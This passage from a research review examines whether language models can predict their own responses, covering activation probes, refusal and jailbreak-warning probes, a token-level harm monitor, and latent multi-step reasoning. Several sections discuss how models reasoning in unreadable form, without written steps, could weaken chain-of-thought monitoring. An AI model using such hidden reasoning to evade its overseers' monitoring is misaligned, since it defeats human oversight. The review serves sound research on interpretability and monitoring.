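- which of four animals the model would add to a story,
- which of five options it would choose after a short explanation,
- whether its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question would be correct,
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be correct.

(Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", but they measured whether the answer was right, not how sure the model was.)

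They scored the first two with a rank correlation, which measures how well the probe puts the responses in order. The second dataset in this table contains prompts from a source that the probe hadn't trained on:

| Property | Models | Same dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Chat | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Number of steps | Chat | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
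| Number of steps | Base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

Some of the skill at predicting length is therefore specific to one collection of prompts. The researchers balanced the data for the other four properties, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for animals, 20% for options and 50% for the last two. The probes beat guessing on all four properties in both datasets.

Dong and colleagues tested probes for length and animals on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family of models, the probes worked better on the larger ones. Size was a poor guide across families, where a larger model could give worse results than a smaller one.

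The researchers tried to keep the first token from revealing the answer. For example, they dropped stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words, and had models explain their choice before making it. But random guessing is a weak baseline, and the main experiments include no classifier that reads only the prompt. In one multiple-choice question about where someone who wants to be around people might go, the right option is "populated areas". Any capable reader knows this before writing an explanation. The probe may well have found an answer the model had already worked out, but another model would have reached the same answer by reading the question.

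Another problem is that Dong and colleagues added examples in which they cut a response off partway and took the activations at the cut. A model that has already written "Step 5" probably has few steps left, so these examples may be easier. The researchers also tested the probes for two of the properties, animals and correct answers, at different points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. For these two properties, at least, some of the information is there before the model writes anything.

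### Probes against the model's own predictions

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to predict two of these properties themselves. In a separate conversation, a chat model estimated how many tokens its answer would have, or said which animal it would choose. The base models got a few worked examples first. The base models did no better than about chance, and the chat models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate on both properties.

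Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their coming responses than they can "explicitly access". Their result is the most direct evidence that a model can fail to predict its own response even though its activations contain the answer. But the comparison between probes and the models' own predictions favours the probes in two ways.

The probes trained on many examples with correct answers, while the models got at most a handful. Training models to predict themselves made a big difference in Binder and colleagues' experiments, so a fairer comparison would train the model on the same examples as the probe. A gap might remain even then, since most of their models couldn't learn to predict a response's length or a story's main character. But those stories were long, whereas Dong and colleagues asked for a single sentence.

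The probe and the model also work from different activations. The probe gets the activations of a model that is about to answer the user. When the model is asked to estimate the length of its answer, it gets a different prompt, and it may never compute the information that the probe found. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the activations from the estimation prompt. If that probe could predict the length, the model would be failing to report something it had already computed. Otherwise, the information probably wasn't available when the model made its estimate.

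The same problem affects Zeng and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.3 70B reports its own answer probabilities poorly, because asking for a report changes the prompt and therefore the activations.

### Early warnings that know when to defer

A probe can be useful without being right about every prompt if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be right. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, and let each probe abstain when its confidence was low.

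To decide when the probe should defer, they used a method based on conformal prediction, which calibrates a classifier on examples that it hasn't trained on. The probe gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers look for the lowest threshold $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions with confidence} \geq q}{\text{all predictions with confidence} \geq q} \geq 0.9.$$

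Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 prompts. The probe's confidence is at least 0.7 on 300 of them, and it is correct on 261 of those, or 87%. Its confidence is at least 0.8 on 200, and it is correct on 184 of those, or 92%. A threshold of 0.7 is too low, but 0.8 is high enough. At 0.8, the probe would predict the outcome for about a fifth of new prompts and defer on the rest.

The accuracy should hold for new prompts that resemble the calibration set. Ashok and May describe this as a provable guarantee, but the standard theorem applies to accuracy averaged over all cases, so it doesn't directly cover a probe that defers on most of them. In one of their tests, accuracy fell to 84%, below the target of 90%.

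These are the results for several kinds of behaviour:

| What the probe predicts | Share of prompts on which it makes a prediction | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | over 83% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | over 15% or 44%, depending on the dataset | over 90% |
| Failing to follow a JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |
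| Giving a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% | high, according to the paper |

The probes could also predict which answer a model would reach after writing out its reasoning. On average, they made a prediction for 37% of the multiple-choice questions. Across 27 datasets, which also covered tasks such as sentiment and toxicity classification, skipping the written reasoning whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% and accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. So for many of these questions, the reasoning made little difference to the answer.

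The refusal result is less clear. The prompts included both malicious and harmless requests, and Ashok and May had told the model to refuse the malicious ones, so a probe that only recognised malicious requests would predict most refusals correctly. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the request would show whether the activations add anything.

The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The system could be valuable even if it only recognises dangerous prompts. But the share of harmless requests it blocks matters as much as the 91%, because blocking every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

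Ashok and May report that the probes do only slightly worse when the output is longer, with a correlation of about −0.06 between output length and probe accuracy. The position of the probe makes a clearer difference. In one set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens of the prompt. Larger Llama models gave better results than smaller ones. But the probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong.

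### Will the answer be right?

Other researchers had more success at predicting errors. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions without answer options, so that a lucky guess was unlikely. To build a very simple probe, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from the "wrong" average to the "correct" one. The further along this line a new question's activations fall, the more likely the model is to answer it correctly.

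They compared the probe with the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier that sees only the question. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right ranks above one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the probe and the classifier both trained only on general trivia:

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question-only classifier |
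|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Excluding the word problems, the probe beat stated confidence in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The exception, shown in this table, was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence beat the probe. A model's report about itself can therefore be better than a probe, at least when the probe was trained on a different subject.

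The comparison with the question-only classifier is more informative than any baseline in the two studies above. On trivia, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. When researchers have plenty of similar questions to learn from, they don't need the activations to predict which ones a model will get wrong. On the four new subjects other than word problems, the probe won in 23 of 24 combinations. (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say that the probe was the strongest method on Olympic medals, but their own results show the classifier ahead for Qwen 2.5 7B.)

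The activations therefore contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that this classifier couldn't get from the question, and that information carries over to new subjects. Other models' activations might contain it too, for example if it reflects how obscure a person or city is. Researchers could check by training a probe on Qwen's activations to predict Llama's errors. If it worked as well as a probe trained on Llama's activations, the information would be more about the question than about Llama.

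The probe failed on word problems. It scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models, and adding more trivia questions to the training data didn't help. One likely reason is that success on a trivia question depends mostly on whether the model has stored a fact, which may be determined by the time it has processed the question, whereas success on a word problem depends on calculations it hasn't done yet.

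The probe trained on trivia failed on word problems, but the activations still seem to contain information about success in mathematics. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each set of questions, every probe did reasonably well on new questions from its own set. The failed transfer also means that "the model's confidence" may not be a single quantity inside the network. The lines for different subjects mostly pointed in unrelated directions, although the one learned from trivia carried over to several other subjects.

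### Watching for harm while the model writes

All of these probes make one prediction before the response begins. *AERIC* (2026) instead describes a monitor that updates its prediction at every token, to stop a harmful response before the user sees the harmful part. The monitor uses activations that the model already computes. On harmful requests, it slowed Qwen3 8B by 2.3%, compared with 79% for a separate safety model that checks the text as it appears.

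The monitor combines three linear scores at each token $t$:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t.$$

The first, $f_t$, estimates whether harmful content will start within a fixed number of tokens. The second, $c_t$, rises when the response looks safe or supportive, which reduces false alarms on emotional but harmless conversations. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the activations have moved from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe responses. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two. The monitor keeps a running average, weighting the new score 30% and the previous average 70%, and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. The trainable part has 387 parameters.

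The main comparison uses two collections of conversations in which the harm is implicit, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. With Qwen3 8B, the monitor's AUROC was 0.71 on one and 0.86 on the other, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for the separate safety model. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases, so the advantage is uncertain. These scores also don't measure forecasting, because they use the running average at the end of the response, when the full text was available.

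A second test comes closer to foresight. The researchers gave two models harmful requests from two collections and recorded how often the monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of the response. The rates for the two collections were 64% and 68% with Qwen3 8B, and 47% and 74% with a small Gemma 4 model. The researchers had set the threshold so that no more than 10% of safe examples in a separate dataset triggered an alarm. But every request in this test was harmful, so an alarm may be a reaction to the request. If the model was about to refuse, the alarm would be false. A test of foresight would have to compare responses to the same request that turned harmful with those that didn't.

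### Does the model use this information?

None of these studies changed the activations to see how the response would change, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work. Such tests matter for prediction too, because Huang, Tao and colleagues found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that the features that best predict correctness on unfamiliar inputs are those that play a causal role in the model's behaviour.

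*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known causal experiment, which studied rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. In the paper's example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that computed only the next word would not select a rhyme until it reached the end of the second line.

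The researchers looked for features in the model, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active at the beginning of the second line. When the researchers suppressed only the "rabbit" feature and had the model write the line again, the line ended with "habit", the next-best rhyme, and when they suppressed only the rhyme feature, it ended with "jaguar".

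The prompt was the same each time, so the change in the ending must have come from the change in the activations. This experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a word in advance and that the choice affected what it wrote. A probe could not have shown that effect, because it could have found "rabbit" in the activations even if the model never used that information.

Other models don't necessarily work this way. Ma and Rui tested three families of open models on couplets, using probes and a causal method called activation patching. For patching, they run the model on a couplet whose first line ends in, for example, "fright", and then on another couplet with a different rhyme. They copy one layer's activations at one position from the second run into the first, and check which rhyme the model writes.

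They applied both methods at the line break, just before the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe there could predict the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at later positions could. The patching results were very different:

| Model | Probe finds the rhyme at the line break | Patching the line break changes the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | in up to 63% of second lines |
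| Qwen3 32B | yes | almost never |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | almost never |

In Qwen and Llama, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme whichever layer the researchers chose. At the end of the second line, these models apparently get the rhyme directly from that word, not from the copy of the information at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may accumulate at the line break simply because the model attends to the rhyme word.

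In Gemma, by contrast, the information moves to the line break around layer 30, largely through five attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Transferring the rhyme through these five heads alone changed 57% of the second lines. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, so the 63% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). It also shows less than the experiment on Claude, because patching changed the sound the line ended with, but the model may not have selected a particular word in advance.

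### How far ahead does the information reach?

Researchers began by looking a few tokens ahead. According to Dong and colleagues, *Future Lens* (Pal and others, 2023) used a linear approximation to estimate the tokens after the next one from a single position in the network. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu and others, 2024) offered two explanations for why activations contain this information. A model might compute something now because it will be useful later, or what it computes for the next token might also happen to be useful for later ones. Wu and others call the first pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. Only pre-caching is planning in the ordinary sense, but a probe can predict later tokens in either case.

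In ordinary text the information fades quickly. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict tokens at various distances in continuations of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that knew only how common each token is. The rhyme word in the couplets was also about eight tokens away on average, and there the probes did far better. (The probes for general text trained on only 1,000 passages, so a larger training set might have revealed a weak signal.)

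This is consistent with the results for longer responses, because length, refusal and the choice among five options are coarse properties that depend heavily on the request. The activations can contain them without containing any particular word. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on teaching models to follow length instructions, also found information about the final length at the first token of the response, mainly from around layer 10. The activations seem to contain a specific word far ahead only when something like a rhyme narrows down the options. Similarly, the models trained by Binder and colleagues could often predict the first letters of their answer but rarely its third word.

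A model's final answer is harder to predict in advance when the model first reasons at length in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues at Tencent trained probes at many points along a model's chain-of-thought to see when its final answer became predictable. They call the models' planning "myopic". The probes gave confident predictions at only a few points, which on maths and logic problems tended to come near the end. Dong and colleagues could predict a final answer from the start, but their models had to write only a short explanation before choosing an option. Each step in a long calculation depends on the one before, so much less of the answer can be ready when the model begins.

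## How could one pass compute a property of an unwritten word?

Predicting even a single letter takes several dependent steps. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" has to arrive at "Fuji", and then at its spelling, before it can answer "u". Binder and colleagues speculate that models do this by self-simulation, with "Fuji" forming in one layer and "u" in a later one, but they didn't examine any model's activations to check.

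### From the prompt to the letter

The model first has to find the prompt inside the hypothetical question and treat it as if it were the whole message. In an ordinary conversation, the model's reply comes straight after the prompt, but here "Mount" is followed by a question about letters. This step may be easy for an unfinished sentence, because a transformer computes probabilities for the next token at every position it reads, including "Mount". It is probably harder for "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", because the text that usually follows such a list in the middle of a message isn't the answer the model would give in a reply.

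The model then has to compute its likely continuation, "Fuji". The layers that do this in ordinary writing could do it here too, which would explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour. After that, the model has to retrieve the spelling of "Fuji", select the second letter, and output "u" instead of "Fuji".

Some of this work can happen in parallel. The model can work out that the question is about a second letter before it has selected a word, but it can't start spelling until it has selected one.

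The model may also represent several candidate words at once, since trained models' predictions partly matched their own probabilities of giving each answer. "Fuji", "Everest" and "Kilimanjaro" could then all be active in the middle layers, each contributing its second letter. In the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "bat", a model that works this way would answer "a", while one that spells only its likeliest word would answer "o". Training on temperature-zero answers rewards "o", so if a trained model still preferred "a" on such prompts, that would be good evidence that it simulates the whole distribution.

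### How depth limits the steps

A network might have ten layers and need three of them to spell a word. If "Fuji" is ready after layer 6, the letter is ready after layer 9, and one layer remains to output it. If "Fuji" is ready only after layer 8, spelling it would require an eleventh layer. The network could then write "Fuji" but not answer a question about its spelling.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of a real network by counting only the operations that have to happen in sequence. A network can add four numbers in two rounds instead of three by adding two pairs at once and then adding the results. The same method adds 1,000 numbers in ten rounds. A transformer can therefore do a great deal of work in one pass, as long as most of it can happen in parallel.

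A longer text adds almost nothing to the sequence. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the upper bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds 20 operations, less than 0.2% of the total. In the ten-layer example, a hundred extra tokens after the question wouldn't help a model whose "Fuji" was ready only after layer 8. Each of those tokens could read "Fuji" only from layer 9 onwards, so none of them would have the three layers that spelling requires.

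Other designs loosen this limit. In a recurrent network, a layer passes its result from each token to the next, so every token can add a step. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest chain can have roughly 1,060 steps instead of 60. Researchers have also proposed models that feed their last layer's activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. Such a model could draft its whole answer in a form that nobody can read, then inspect that draft even if it were forbidden to write out its reasoning.

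### Do extra tokens help anyway?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, carry no information about the problem, but they can still help a model compute an answer, at least when the work can be done in parallel. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), filler can match chain-of-thought on certain tasks, but the commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with it on common question-answering and maths tests.

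Newer models do benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems to solve without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt either included the numbers from 1 to 300 or stated the problem five times. On generated arithmetic problems, stating the problem ten times raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. GPT-4 showed no measurable gain from either method on the arithmetic problems.

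One of the arithmetic problems, with $//$ for division rounded down, is

$$(77+56) - \big(-65 - ((-35 \times 23)\,//\,30)\times(-68)\big).$$

It has six operations, and five of them form a chain: multiply, divide, multiply, subtract, subtract. Only 77 + 56 can be computed independently of the chain. Extra tokens give a model more places to do such independent calculations, or to try several approaches at once, but the model's layers still have to compute the five chained steps in order. Greenblatt didn't examine what the models compute on the extra tokens, and notes that the tokens may help only with arithmetic.

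The bracket and label that Naphade and colleagues require before an answer therefore act as a small amount of filler. They let the model do more work in parallel, but not carry out a longer chain of steps.

### Does it matter where the question comes?

One pass could compute a property of an unwritten word because a token can use only the text before it. A reader made this point about filler in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saying that only tokens after a problem can compute something about it.

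In the examples from Binder and colleagues, the property question comes after the prompt. At "Mount", the model may already represent "Fuji" as the likely next word, but the request for one of its letters hasn't appeared yet. At later tokens, the model has to retrieve "Fuji" from that position, which takes some of the remaining layers, and then spell it.

Suppose the message starts by asking for the second letter of the model's continuation and ends with "Near the summits of Mount". The model can process the instruction in the early layers, while "Fuji" is still forming, and start spelling the word as soon as it is ready, which saves a little depth. But the message now ends with an unfinished sentence, so the model may complete it with "Fuji" instead of giving the letter.

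A researcher could also put the prompt both before and after the question, so that the model reads the second copy with the question already in view. Repetition helped with maths, perhaps for a similar reason, since a model reading the second copy of a problem has already seen all of it. If self-prediction improved when the question came first or the prompt appeared twice, that would suggest that some wrong letters come from running out of layers rather than from a lack of knowledge.

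### How does a model know the spelling?

A model never receives letters, so it has to learn spelling from clues in its training text, such as typing errors, rhymes, alphabetical lists and words with hyphens between their letters. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) cites several older papers on the subject, including *Models in a Spelling Bee*, which found that language models "implicitly learn the character composition of tokens".

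It is less clear where the network stores this knowledge, but the layers above the embedding must contribute to spelling. A token's spelling never changes, so it could be stored in the token's embedding. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested this by training classifiers to predict the letter at a given position from the embedding alone. A linear classifier couldn't do it, so the researchers switched to a small three-layer neural network. They titled that part of their paper "Embeddings do not Know Characters", even though the language models could spell single tokens when asked.

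This is a problem for self-simulation. When "Fuji" is in the text, the model can start processing its spelling in the first layer. But when "Fuji" is only the word the model is about to write, its representation forms partway up the network, possibly above the layers that normally help with spelling. A standard transformer can't return to those layers without writing a token, so its higher layers would need a second copy of the spelling information. A model could therefore spell "Fuji" perfectly when reading it but fail to give its second letter before writing it.

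To separate the two abilities, a researcher could ask, as a control, for the second letter of "Fuji" with the word in the question, again without written reasoning. If a model gave the right letter 99% of the time here and 50% of the time in self-prediction, the extra errors would come from predicting the wrong word or failing to spell a word it hadn't read, rather than from ordinary spelling.

Training might also make a word's spelling easier for a model to access. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds character information to the embeddings and reports consistent improvements across model sizes and standard benchmarks, most of which have little to do with spelling. It would be interesting to give such models a letter test. The unwritten word never enters through an embedding, so better embeddings might help a model spell the words it reads but not the word it is about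 to write.

### Two steps, three steps and more

Self-simulation is a special case of answering a question in several steps without writing them down. Multi-step questions about facts are easier to study. For example, to say which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model must first find his age and then the matching element.

A model can sometimes answer such questions correctly while skipping a step. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might correctly answer "the United States" just because she is American. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this shortcut by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in the usual way. This failure doesn't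 rule out self-simulation, because self-prediction doesn't depend on combining two newly learned facts. A model already tends to write "Fuji" and has already learned spelling before anyone trains it to predict itself.

Models had improved a lot by the end of 2025. These are results on a set of questions about real facts, in which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time:

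| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four steps. The scores for Claude and Gemini include the help of filler. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% on two steps and 18% on three. (Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test started its answer for it and discarded any reply that came back with reasoning, so some hidden reasoning could have slipped through.)

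One more step can make a big difference even when a model handles the earlier ones well. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Others asked for the element whose atomic number equals a sum of this kind:

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

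The extra step resembles the one in self-prediction. In both cases the model has to reach an answer it doesn't write and use it to look up something else. Opus 4.5 surely knows the elements, so its drop to 7.3% must come mostly from having to recall one at the end of a chain. (The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, which may account for a small part of the drop.)

Recalling facts seems harder than taking the steps themselves. When the text included tables of all the relevant facts and several copies of the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. A model predicting its own words has no spelling table, so it has to recall the letters.

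OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can do considerably more. One question concerns an airport named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number, so it needs a property of a word that it never writes. The question comes in four versions, each of which hides the city behind one more clue:

| What the question gives | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
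|---|---|---|
| The city, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be luck, but the fall from 100% to 20% is too large to be luck. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. Another question required identifying a grain, taking the first three letters of its name and finding a physicist whose first name starts with them. Astra answered correctly on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

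These questions show that a 2026 model can use the spelling of an unwritten word in the middle of a longer chain. They don't show that it can predict itself, because the right inventor is the same for every model. But they do remove one reason to doubt self-simulation, which is that a single pass might be too short for it.

### Why newer models do better

Part of the answer is better pretraining. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain-of-thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as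 they become more intelligent. draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a collection of evidence on the same question.

Lower perplexity and a strong correlation don't show what changes inside the network. A better model might arrive at "Fuji" in an earlier layer, leaving more layers to work out the spelling. It might also store the same spelling knowledge in more layers, so that it can still retrieve the spelling of a word it arrives at late. Either change would make self-prediction easier, and researchers could check for both by comparing the layer at which a probe first detects the coming word in older and newer models.

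Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token. In the ten-layer example, a second run through the layers would bring "Fuji" back to the ones that help with spelling. A loop can also carry far more information than a single written token. Looping may be why Astra does so well, even though its total depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

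### Why long outputs should be out of reach

If a model predicts itself by simulation, its accuracy should fall sharply after the first word. Suppose again that the model needs six of its ten layers to compute "Fuji". It can't start on the next word until layer 7, and if that word also needs six layers, the model runs out of layers before it finishes. It can still work out the letters of "Fuji" in the layers that remain. This would explain why the trained models of 2024 did much better on early letters than on second and third words. They still got some second words right, perhaps because some words come in fixed pairs, such as "New York", and the model can choose both together.

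A model would need hundreds of passes to simulate a 500-word story word by word. A looped transformer that went through its layers twice might simulate one more word, but not a whole story. More training doesn't remove the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems, however many operations they do in parallel.

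The argument applies only to properties that depend on the exact words. A model reviewing a film might decide to praise it before choosing any words, and it could then easily predict the review's sentiment without simulating the text. Most of the models that Binder and colleagues trained also failed to predict sentiment, so depth alone doesn't explain that failure. The models either hadn't settled on a verdict when they answered or couldn't report the one they had.

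### Other routes to the same letter

A model could also answer "u" without simulating anything. It could have a stored habit, such as a learned link between prompts about mountains and the letter "u". It could take a shortcut from the prompt, just as a reader might expect one insult to follow another. In both cases, the model gets the property from the prompt without computing "Fuji". Or it might have formed a plan while reading the prompt, as some models do with rhymes, and look up that plan when asked.

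All of these routes can lead to the right letter, so we can't tell from accuracy which one a model uses. The 2024 experiments are evidence against a fixed list of habits and against shortcuts that any model could learn, but they don't show that "Fuji" is active in the network when the model answers "u".

To find out, researchers would have to change the unwritten word while leaving the prompt alone. They could locate the pattern of activity that stands for "Fuji", replace it with the pattern for "Everest", and check whether the model's answer changes from "u" to "v". It also matters where they make the swap. The property question comes after the prompt, so the activations at "Mount" can't depend on it. If the word is already there and the model uses it, the model had worked out its continuation before anyone asked about a letter. The routes therefore lead to different results:

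| How the model reaches "u" | Answer after a swap at "Mount" | Answer after a swap at the property question |
|---|---|---|
| It goes straight from the prompt to the letter | u | u |
| It looks up a word it formed while reading the prompt | v | v |
| It works out the word only after the question | u | v |

The researchers should also swap in "Rushmore", whose second letter is "u". If the answer stays "u" for "Rushmore" and becomes "v" for "Everest", the model is using the spelling of the new word. If both swaps change the answer, they may only have damaged the computation.

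The swap has to be narrow. Copying all the activations from a prompt about the world's highest mountain would also copy information about the prompt itself, so even a model that relied on a shortcut might answer "v". If a swap changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the word elsewhere, so the researchers would have to try several positions and layers before ruling out self-simulation.

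Binder and colleagues suggest studying the mechanism in models with public weights, such as Llama 70B. Blandfort and Pawar have since trained the newer Llama 3.3 70B on similar questions, which makes it a good candidate. Repeating the swap in one layer after another would also show the last layer at which "Everest" still changes the letter. Later layers are too late for spelling, so this would directly measure how early a model must settle on a word to answer a question about it.

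## Does success show that a model has access to itself?

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what they say and do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access. In a language model, privileged access would be information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and behavioural data lacks. The main argument that models have it comes from the cross-prediction experiments by Binder and colleagues:

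1. A model predicts its own outputs better than another model does.
2. The other model had the same data about those outputs.
3. So the first model used information that the other model lacked.

### Do models always predict themselves better?

Binder and colleagues found a clear self-prediction advantage for letters and words, but none when Llama 70B had to predict whether it would back down if asked "Are you sure?"

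Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They trained models to predict whether a proposed edit to a conversation would change a model's behaviour. In one example, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. After the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

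This may be because the causes are visible in the prompt. Names like "max" and "min" could mislead many readers, so an outsider can guess their effect. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as models trained on their own behaviour, even though it saw only the conversations and had no special training.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used the same two models and got mixed results. In one task, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations with those from another prompt and had both models predict the new output. In the other, the models predicted how an answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. These are the shares of predictions that were completely right:

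| Task | Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replaced activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Qwen predicted Llama's response to a removed hint much better than Llama did. But Llama was generally bad at this task, and did slightly worse after training than before, so a lack of skill may have hidden any advantage it had in predicting itself. The results on replaced activations are clearer. Even without seeing the new activations, Qwen got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with them. Much of Qwen's advantage must therefore come from knowing how it tends to complete the sentence, not from reading the activations.

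### Did the other model have the same data?

In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, both models trained on the same number of examples, and more examples didn't help the outside model. But a model can fail to learn something its data contain. GPT-4o may have still relied on its own habits when it predicted Llama, and a better learner might have predicted Llama more accurately from the same examples. For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar argue that the average behaviour of other models is a stronger control than one model trained on a limited set of examples.

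In other studies, the outside model has far less to go on. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

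$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that these explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior".

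That conclusion is too strong, because the outside model had only one of the first model's answers. Two models can give the same diagnosis for different reasons, one because of the patient's age and the other because of chest pain. A record of a thousand diagnoses might have shown the outside model which of these affected the first model's diagnosis. Most of the models could also reason in writing before they answered, and access to that reasoning may be why they explained themselves better. Gemma 3 doesn't reason this way, and it had the smallest advantage, though still a clear one.

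### Is the question about the model or about the world?

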